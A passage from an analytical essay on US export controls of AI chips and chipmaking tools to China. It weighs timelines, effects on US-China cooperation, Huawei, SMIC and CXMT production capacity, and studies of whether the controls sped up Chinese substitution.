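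An arrival in 2031 is the difficult case because the 2025 tool controls will have begun to work, but their first year will probably make little difference. Chinese factories keep the machines they already have, and the controls only stop them from adding more. Manheim made this point to Grunewald, who had cited forecasters expecting AI to match the best human programmers in 2029 or the early 2030s. Manheim replied that, for people with those timelines, extra chips arriving in 2030 come too late.

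By 2036 the tool controls could matter most, provided China has not replaced the foreign machines. Grunewald thought China would lack EUV for at least another five years and plausibly well into the 2030s. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of the controls. The chips that China bought or failed to buy in 2025 will mostly be scrap by 2036. The chip ban's lasting effect will be whatever it kept China from doing in the meantime, weighed against how much it helped Huawei.

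The case for controls on either timeline therefore rests on two policies, the chip ban if AI arrives early and the tool ban if it arrives later. A supporter who expects AI in 2036 or after can defend the tool ban on Grunewald's lags alone, but would also need something like Mowshowitz's argument that Beijing would protect Huawei anyway to defend the chip ban. The lags are one researcher's estimates of when an effect begins, not of how large it is.

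### Do the controls make cooperation harder?

Manheim never withdrew his worry that fighting over hardware makes it harder to cooperate against a loss of control over AI. The forum commenter alesziegler developed the same objection further in early 2026, after Trump agreed to sell H200s to China. Contrary to the usual view, Ziegler finds export controls somewhat easier to defend if superintelligence is far off, but still considers them wrong.

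Ziegler argues that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that rivalry between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle to one. Hostile steps in AI therefore do the most damage when trust is most valuable. Controls make sense on short timelines only to someone confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well, and much better than superintelligence built in China. Ziegler considers that confidence unfounded.

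On long timelines, the argument is that the controls weaken a deterrent to war. Countries that attack their neighbours risk becoming pariahs and losing normal trade, as Russia has, and this deters others. By restricting sales of an ordinary commercial product to a country it doesn't otherwise treat as a pariah, Washington reduces the benefit of staying in good standing. Wildeford answered that countries in good standing routinely face restrictions on fighter jets, satellite parts and nuclear technology. Ziegler replied that chips are more like steel or oil. Even if that is true, China would lose far more trade by invading Taiwan than it has lost to the chip controls, so the deterrent can't have weakened much. Ziegler was also less sure of this argument than of the first.

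Wildeford's main reply was that a pause requires leverage. He argued that China will agree to one if the alternative is a race it is losing, but has no reason to agree if it has equal compute. He said disarmament should be part of the treaty, not come before it. He also thought the controls had already harmed diplomatic relations, so easing them would give up the advantage without restoring trust.

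Ziegler agreed that a deal requires leverage, but said the United States already has plenty and has too little of China's trust. Neither Biden nor Trump had imposed the controls to negotiate a pause, so Beijing had no reason to read them that way. Lifting a hostile measure does restore some trust, much as markets partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his 2025 tariffs. Ziegler would first offer China an international framework and impose controls only if it refused, stating the reason openly.

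Grunewald responded that a president might be able to try one plan and then the other, but everyone else has to allow for several badly coordinated plans going on at once. He thought a world without a pause agreement was much more likely, and that in that world the controls give American developers slack that, "one can hope", they will use for safety. He also doubted that easing the controls unilaterally would do much to bring about a deal. Ziegler accepted that their disagreement came down to roughly these two judgments.

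The academic literature mostly treats the harm to cooperation as a possibility that nobody has measured. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "antagonizing China" among the potential side effects for researchers to study. It also lists the loss of a way to monitor China's chips. If the controls push China to make its own, other countries lose the chance to build in monitoring devices that a future agreement might need to check that both sides were complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions modelled on those for nuclear weapons, takes the opposite side. It argues that countries controlling the chip supply can use this bottleneck to discourage unsafe AI development anywhere.

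*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments that drop safety rules for a short lead accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits". This criticism applies to the chip controls only if the lead they create encourages such deregulation. Washington could restrict chips and also regulate its own labs, but the fear of China that makes the restrictions popular also makes regulation difficult.

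Events since 2022 count against the stronger claim that controls prevent cooperation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the controls have affected cooperation on AI, but American and Chinese researchers still write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In November 2024, two years after the first controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The controls also haven't produced anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, and Washington has repeatedly loosened them.

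The Cold War is a longer test. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout, yet the United States signed major arms treaties with it in 1972 and 1987. Ziegler has since suggested that such treaties became possible only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and that China will likewise refuse any deal that leaves it behind. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a partial exception, because the American arsenal was then several times larger than the Soviet one. But the ban limited testing, not arsenals, and a pause in AI would be closer to a limit on arsenals.

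A modest version of the objection still holds. The controls probably make a deep agreement somewhat harder to reach, though nobody can say by how much, because neither government has seriously tried to negotiate one. Wildeford's answer also holds only for a limited time. If China can make enough good chips after 2035, as he expects, the leverage will be mostly gone by then, so Washington would have to use it in the next decade.

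## How long China needs to replace foreign chips and tools

Wildeford expects China to catch up in chipmaking after 2035, and Grunewald thinks it may lack EUV machines well into the 2030s. These dates are more credible for some steps of chip production than for others. Chinese chip designers are about four years behind Nvidia. The best lithography machine made in China resembles one ASML released in 2008. In packaging, Chinese companies have decades of experience and can still buy most of the tools.

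How long China needs also depends on whether "replace" means self-sufficiency, where its factories can fill its own companies' orders, or parity, where it can make as much computing power as Nvidia does. A country can become self-sufficient while falling further from parity, and people often use a figure for one to settle an argument about the other.

### Chip design and software

Chinese companies have the least to learn in design. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire said that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, which TSMC manufactured. He said that after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, when it made a substantially worse one.

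Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI, and about a seventh as many 4-bit operations as the B300. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so the Ascend 960, due in 2027, should roughly match the H100 of 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200 of late 2024. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will stay about four years behind Nvidia.

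McGuire expected no Chinese chip to match the H100 before the last quarter of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of remarks by the Huawei executive Eric Xu, gives early 2027 as the date. The earlier date changes one of Epoch AI's headline figures, which is that it expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Epoch AI's figure divides the 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second of Nvidia's new Rubin chip by the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's 950. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, the ratio falls to about 9.

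Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, which can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its next system, due by the end of 2026, links 8,192. At that size, data travelling between distant chips has to share connections, so performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. In his analyses for the government, McGuire assumed that China could combine chips with no loss of performance. He still saw a large gap because China could build so few of these systems.

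The time China needs to match Nvidia's software is harder to estimate. Huawei first released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. Heavy use by Chinese labs could improve it quickly, as Huang fears. Huawei's chip design arm claims that the software barrier has fallen considerably over the past 18 months because developers of leading models now depend less on CUDA. DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascend chips easier to use. But Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

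Cambricon, a Beijing company partly backed by the state, also designs AI chips and aims to make 500,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce memory as Huawei, so lower output of Huawei's Ascend chips may offset much of any increase in Cambricon's.

### Fabrication without EUV

SMIC's densest process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects that through 2030 SMIC will stay at about half of TSMC's density and get no further than the 5-nanometre generation.

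The obstacle is the wavelength of the light. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers everything engineers do to sharpen the image and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Their half-pitch limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, so lines have to sit at least 72 nanometres apart, and nearer 80 in practice. A 7-nanometre chip needs some lines about 40 nanometres apart, and a 5-nanometre chip about 30. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller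 aperture of 0.33 its half-pitch limit is about 10 nanometres.

Multi-patterning gets DUV to about 40 nanometres with two passes and about 20 with four, so in principle it can print the 5-nanometre generation and beyond. But each extra pass slows production. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, but only about 80 when a layer needs four exposures. Factories can use fewer exposures by coating and etching each printed line so that it becomes two, though this adds steps on other machines and more exposures to trim the lines.

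The extra passes also ruin some chips. Each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, on lines perhaps 15 nanometres wide, and every added step is another chance for dust or misalignment. If 40 extra steps each spoiled 1 percent of the chips, a third of them would be lost. Optics doesn't prevent SMIC from going beyond 5 nanometres, but multi-patterning stops being worthwhile when the extra passes take up so many machines and spoil so many chips that a factory gets less computing power from the finer process than from the coarser one. Epoch AI thinks SMIC could go further with DUV, but at lower speed, higher cost and greater risk.

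SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips that work. Asia Society, a New York policy institute, cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many good chips. These figures are consistent only if the cost is per wafer, which would make a working SMIC chip more than four times as expensive as the TSMC equivalent.

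Low yields hurt large chips most. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) is

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950, which is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller. The 70 percent is an assumption, and the other percentages depend on it.

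### Lithography machines

SMIC makes its best chips on DUV machines it bought from ASML, and Chinese factories still buy the less advanced models. China has begun to make its own DUV machines, according to *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026). The report identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A single anonymous source confirmed the story to Reuters and said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

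Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares those numbers with ASML's, which installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. An earlier Chinese prototype, which SMIC began testing in September 2025, was comparable to an ASML model from 2008. The target for using it on production lines was 2027. Many of the parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back production, so further controls could stop it. Even if Aishengna meets its own 2027 target, its output will be about 15 percent of ASML's, and its machines will be worse.

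China has come much further with other tools. Chinese suppliers provided 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Their share passed 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition and reached 25 percent in measurement. It was lowest in lithography, at 18 percent, and most of that was for older chips and packaging. Beijing now requires at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic, which gives the toolmakers customers regardless of how good their machines are.

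Public knowledge of China's EUV machine comes mainly from one Reuters investigation of December 2025, which relied on anonymous sources. They described a prototype completed in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) relays that former ASML engineers built it under false names with parts from older ASML machines. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. TrendForce (2025) reported that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Tom's Hardware describes it only as a light-source machine that has yet to expose a wafer. A lithography machine also needs precision mirrors and lenses, which StratNews Global, republishing the Reuters text, names as a major remaining problem.

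Little reported since then suggests an earlier date. In July 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years from production. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Commercial machines need about 500 watts or more. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that the company seems to measure power where the light is produced, before the mirrors absorb much of it, and did not switch the device on at the exhibition. A university team in Harbin has reached around 100 watts. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that experts who spoke to the *Korea Herald* doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

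ASML's history is a rough guide. Its EUV demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and chips made with EUV did not reach customers in volume until 2019. China may need less than those twelve years because it can copy a working design and hire people who built it. But 2028 and 2030 are dates for a first working chip, and a machine that prints one good chip can still be years away from printing thousands of wafers a week.

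### High-bandwidth memory

For the next two years, memory limits Huawei more than lithography does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in September 2025. According to Epoch AI, China's main memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is about two generations behind the Korean companies. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

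Reports on CXMT's progress with HBM conflict. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry sources who told a Korean outlet in 2026 that the company was still testing its HBM3 and probably wouldn't mass-produce it that year. In September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed a report that CXMT had begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a newer type, and planned a large expansion for 2027. Both could be true, since small-scale production can mean samples for customers to test. If CXMT is only making samples, the 2026 forecast is too high.

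Huawei has designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates its answer, while processing the prompt takes mostly arithmetic. Huawei therefore sells a version for processing prompts, the 950PR, which probably uses ordinary Chinese memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. It saves HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes per second and handles generation and training.

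The shortage also shows in prices. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. But in September 2026, Reuters' sources put the indicated price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. At that price, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and less than a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

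Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. This gap narrows faster than any other in the supply chain, provided CXMT expands as planned.

### Packaging and stacked chips

For decades, chip companies have sent chips to China for assembly, which has given the Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian scale and experience. The memory maker YMTC already bonds layers of silicon directly to each other, copper to copper. American controls don't cover most of the machines for this bonding, though they do cover some of the tools that make and fill the vertical wiring. Asia Society nevertheless argues that China cannot supply enough advanced packaging for large numbers of AI chips.

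Huawei hopes to use this strength to get around SMIC's limits. Its "LogicFolding" technique splits a processor across two bonded layers, fitting twice as many transistors in the same area. Huawei has begun mass production of a phone chip made this way and reports 53.5 percent more transistors per square millimetre, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. The company wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

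AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips. A two-layer stack works only if both layers do. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, half of such stacks would work at the size of a phone chip, but only about 1 percent would at 800 square millimetres. A phone chip also draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and heat is difficult to remove from the middle of a stack. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack layers made on a much finer TSMC process.

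### From wafers to computing power

A rough calculation shows which of these steps matters most now. SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested. SMIC needs many of these wafers for phone chips and other customers, so the calculation assumes that 20,000 a month go to Ascend chips. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, allowing for waste at the edge. The calculation also assumes that 35 percent of the dies work and that 75 percent of chips survive packaging, as in McGuire's more generous case. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies and has half the performance of an H100.

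- 20,000 wafers × 12 months = 240,000 wafers a year
- 240,000 × 143 dies × 35 percent = 12 million good dies
- 12 million ÷ 2 dies per chip × 75 percent = 4.5 million chips
- 4.5 million × 0.5 = about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year

This leaves out memory. The table varies only the yield and compares the result with the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

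| Share of dies that work | Ascend 950s a year | H100-equivalents a year | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 million | 0.6 million | 3 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 6 percent |
| 35 percent | 4.5 million | 2.3 million | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.4 million | 3.2 million | 14 percent |

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is much lower than most of these figures, because it expects Huawei to run out of memory first. Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026, or 0.12 million H100-equivalents. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, adds 750,000 chips and brings the total to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents. Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM raises the total to 1.5 million chips, or 0.88 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

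On these assumptions, wafers rather than memory would limit Ascend 950 production only if SMIC's yield fell below about 8 percent. A breakthrough at SMIC would therefore do little for Huawei's output this year, while one at CXMT could multiply it.

Higher yields also can't make up for the scale of China's shortfall in the near term. McGuire estimated that Huawei would need 200 million chips to equal Nvidia's output in 2027. If 30 percent of dies work and half of the advanced wafers go to Ascend, that would take 11 million wafers, more than eleven times the capacity SemiAnalysis projected for SMIC that year. Huawei's faster roadmap might halve that number, but it would still be out of reach.

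Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output by then. If China's memory industry grows very fast, that could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030. Wafers would then probably become the limit again. At 35 percent yield, a wafer gives about nine H100-equivalents, or eleven on SMIC's next process, which is 20 percent denser. Making 12 to 18 million on that process would take about 90,000 to 130,000 wafers a month for Ascend alone. SMIC would have to expand greatly or improve its yield, or Huawei would have to rely on its own new factories. SemiAnalysis thinks these could rival SMIC's capacity as early as 2026, according to The Decoder.

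Estimates of past production vary just as widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, four times what the Commerce Department thought SMIC could make. Both estimates could be right, because many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Public evidence suggests that Chinese labs use domestic chips much more to run models than to train them. In the best-known attempt at training, DeepSeek could not complete a run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as a sign that Huawei's software was immature.

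There is good evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can run AI models. DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and Global Times notes that an open-source project lists several Huawei systems that can run it, so anyone with the hardware can check. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. On paper, they would equal about 80,000 H100s.

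Claims about training are harder to verify because a finished model contains no record of the chips used to train it. Brookings says the coding model GLM-5 relied entirely on domestic chips, which may be true, but "relied" could refer to running the model as well as training it. Even a developer that used domestic chips for the final training run may have used foreign ones for earlier experiments. Huawei says it trained its Pangu models on its Ascend chips, but it sells those chips and so has an interest in saying this.

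Zhipu, the developer of GLM, is clearly short of chips. After releasing the earlier GLM 4.7, it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at a fifth of the previous daily number, according to Asia Society. If a strong model has been trained wholly on Chinese chips, then Chinese hardware can do the job at some scale, but we would still know little about how many such models China could train at once or how many people could use them.

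### Self-sufficiency by 2028

Some press reports claim that Chinese suppliers could meet 90 percent of the country's AI chip needs by 2028, a figure that probably comes from the investment research firm Bernstein. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum post by gotodistance, gives the fullest version of Bernstein's forecast. Chinese customers would buy $88 billion of AI chips in 2028, including $82 billion (93 percent) from Chinese companies. Chinese companies could make $91 billion worth, which is the basis for a "self-sufficiency rate" of 104 percent.

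Bernstein measured the domestic share by spending. If a Chinese company spent 93 percent of its chip budget on Ascend 950DTs at the September 2026 price and 7 percent on B300s at $40,000 each, the Ascends would provide only 68 percent of its computing power. The domestic share can also rise just because foreign companies sell less. If Nvidia sold nothing to China, Chinese suppliers would have 100 percent of the legal market however few chips they made.

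The forecast also depends on supply growing quickly. Bernstein expected Chinese supply to grow from $19 billion in 2026 to $39 billion in 2027, with shortages in both years, and then to more than double in 2028. CXMT is supposed to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month that year, so a delay there would probably delay self-sufficiency too. By Dwarkesh Patel's figure, $88 billion is little more than a third of Nvidia's yearly revenue, so China could meet all of its own demand and still make a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

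Peddie's *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions* reports that several cities aim for 70 percent self-sufficiency in AI chips by 2027, and that Beijing aims for 100 percent. Xu says that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but that Huawei can't meet demand there. The *Global Times* cites SMIC's capacity of 1.12 million wafers a month, a figure that counts smaller eight-inch wafers and includes every kind of chip. In the larger wafers that AI chips use, SMIC's total is about 500,000 a month. SemiAnalysis puts its capacity for advanced chips at 60,000, or about an eighth of that.

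ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports that JPMorgan expects Chinese companies to ship 5 million AI chips in 2028, up from about 1 million in 2025. If each chip matched an H100, as the Ascend 960 roughly should, the total would be about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei with Chinese memory, though JPMorgan's forecast covers more companies and perhaps more chips without HBM. The total would still be only about 5 percent of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year.

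| Forecaster | What it expects | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, via gotodistance | Chinese suppliers have 93 percent of China's market in 2028 | Sales in dollars |
| JPMorgan, via ProPakistani | 5 million Chinese AI chips in 2028 | Chips of any quality |
| McGuire, on ChinaTalk | Matching Nvidia in 2027 is "not possible" | Total computing power |
| Epoch AI | Huawei makes about 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM | Total computing power |
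| Epoch AI | Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Speed of the best chip |

These forecasts differ much less than the headlines do. China may well supply most of its own AI chip market by the end of the decade, but none of these forecasters expects it to match Nvidia by then. There are fewer estimates for the years after 2030. Whether Wildeford's date of 2035 is about right depends mostly on whether China by then has a production EUV machine or can bond large, hot AI dies without losing most of them.

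## Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

China would be building a chip industry even without American export controls, so new Chinese factories and better Chinese chips don't prove that the controls backfired. The crossover date depends on how China's future industry compares with the one it would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe.

The chip ban raises demand for Chinese chips, while the tool ban limits how many good ones Chinese factories can make. The chip ban does little to increase Huawei's output as long as the company is short of memory and has more orders than it can fill. Extra demand raises Huawei's prices and profits, but output grows only after Huawei and its suppliers have spent the money on factories and better designs.

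### Plans and money before October 2022

Beijing set out to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before the controls. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap called for China to make immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a 2026 European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, puts the spending of China's national chip fund at about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in a second that began in 2019.

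In lithography, where the controls are strictest, China is a little behind its government's 2015 schedule. Its immersion machines reportedly went into production a year and a half late, and its first working EUV chip may not come until around 2030. There is no sign of a large speedup, though China might have been even later without the controls, since governments often miss such targets.

American policy changed Chinese behaviour, and much of the change came before 2022. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, and Chinese leaders took this as proof that China had to become self-reliant. In 2019, the year Washington listed Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones. Measuring the acceleration only from October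 2022 therefore misses some of what American policy caused.

CSIS distinguishes between China's desire to replace foreign chipmaking tools and its ability to do so. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies more eager to buy domestic tools while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to hire American experts and buy American parts, and that the 2022 rules then took much of that help away. Another is that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and had less money for domestic ones. CSIS can't tell which is right, and its data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts.

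Its figures also stop in 2024, and the best evidence for acceleration is newer. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 was 9.6 percent according to CSIS and 15 percent according to Bernstein. By 2025 it had reached 35 percent, more than double even the higher estimate. Some of this growth comes from Beijing's requirement that half the equipment in new capacity be Chinese. But the controls probably contributed to that requirement too, because Beijing would have had less reason to make its factories buy worse machines if it could have counted on ASML and Applied Materials.

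The evidence from ordinary chips is weaker. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese manufacturers are switching to domestic suppliers to protect themselves against further restrictions. It also reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, but most of that period came before the controls.

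Open trade can also build up competitors. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and some of the suppliers it helped improve now serve its Chinese rivals. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese chipmakers to get the most out of their equipment and sometimes did contract research for them. Without the controls, China would have had less reason to replace the foreign toolmakers but would have kept learning from them.

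### What Beijing did when it could buy again

Washington eased the chip ban in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times Beijing limited what its companies could buy. After the Trump administration promised licences for the H20, Beijing stopped its biggest technology companies from buying chips that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing claimed that Chinese chips were now as good, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews.

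The H200 was a harder case, because Chinese labs needed it to train large models. In January 2026 Chinese officials told companies to pause purchases, then said they would approve them only in special cases such as university research. They also considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a set share of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Security worries also played a part. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions Chinese fears that the chips could pick up hidden vulnerabilities while passing through the United States.

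By July the shortage of training chips had become serious enough for Beijing to allow some imports of Nvidia's H200s. Companies could apply to buy them if they stated how many they wanted and why, but the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be less than a tenth of the Chinese demand Nvidia had reportedly expected for the year, which was more than two million. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the aim was to ease a temporary bottleneck while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

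In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick of CSET argues that Beijing takes a portfolio approach. It wants American chips now and Chinese chips later, and pursues both whatever Washington does. It has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference. Since Beijing knows that Washington could cut off its supply again at any time, Bresnick expects it to keep subsidising its chipmakers during any pause in the controls. On his account, strict controls add little to China's push for self-sufficiency but do slow its AI progress.

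This is good evidence about what selling chips would achieve today. Huang's plan to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform needs large sales, and Beijing allowed only small ones. The same evidence is much weaker on what would have happened without controls, because in 2022 Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Beijing was not rationing its chips. Beijing is cautious in 2026 partly because it was cut off. The controls may therefore have sped up substitution in a way that Washington can't reverse by lifting them.

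### Chinese firms that lost American suppliers

Economists have tried to measure the effect of controls by comparing Chinese firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that didn't. The study that most supports the claim that controls backfire concerns an older rule, from June 2007, in which BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review.

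*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and filed 41 percent more patents, and the effect grew over the following years. Patent applications in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled among the Chinese suppliers that already sold these firms the controlled products.

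These effects are large, but they don't apply neatly to advanced chips. BIS chose which products to drop partly based on whether China could buy them elsewhere and how useful they were to its military, so the two groups of firms differed from the start. Liu and colleagues checked for earlier differences in trend and repeated the comparison with matched firms, which reduces this concern. The bigger problem is that more patents and research don't always produce a working substitute. A firm can patent part of a lithography machine many years before it can sell the machine.

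Evidence on the Entity List, which names individual companies, is mixed. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners were, if anything, more likely to file patents after being listed. Chinese firms whose technology fed into the sanctioned fields also filed modestly more patents.

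Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, examined the accounts of listed firms from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on a measure of solvency, so the firms shrank but generally did not fail. The three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Their literature review cites four recent studies that found listed firms became more innovative, the opposite of the World Bank's result.

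The studies agree more about suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the New York Fed paper that Triolo cites, found that targeted Chinese firms replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. The new Chinese suppliers gain, though the firms that lost their American ones may well suffer. Huawei has experienced both, first losing TSMC as a supplier and later gaining customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia.

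*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings in the fields the controls targeted with filings in other fields. In the targeted fields, American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent, while Chinese inventors' applications did not change significantly at home and fell abroad. This is evidence that the controls did not cause a general surge of Chinese invention, which should also have appeared in those fields. Patents take time to be filed and published, so a later surge is possible.

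### Foreign tools after the tool ban

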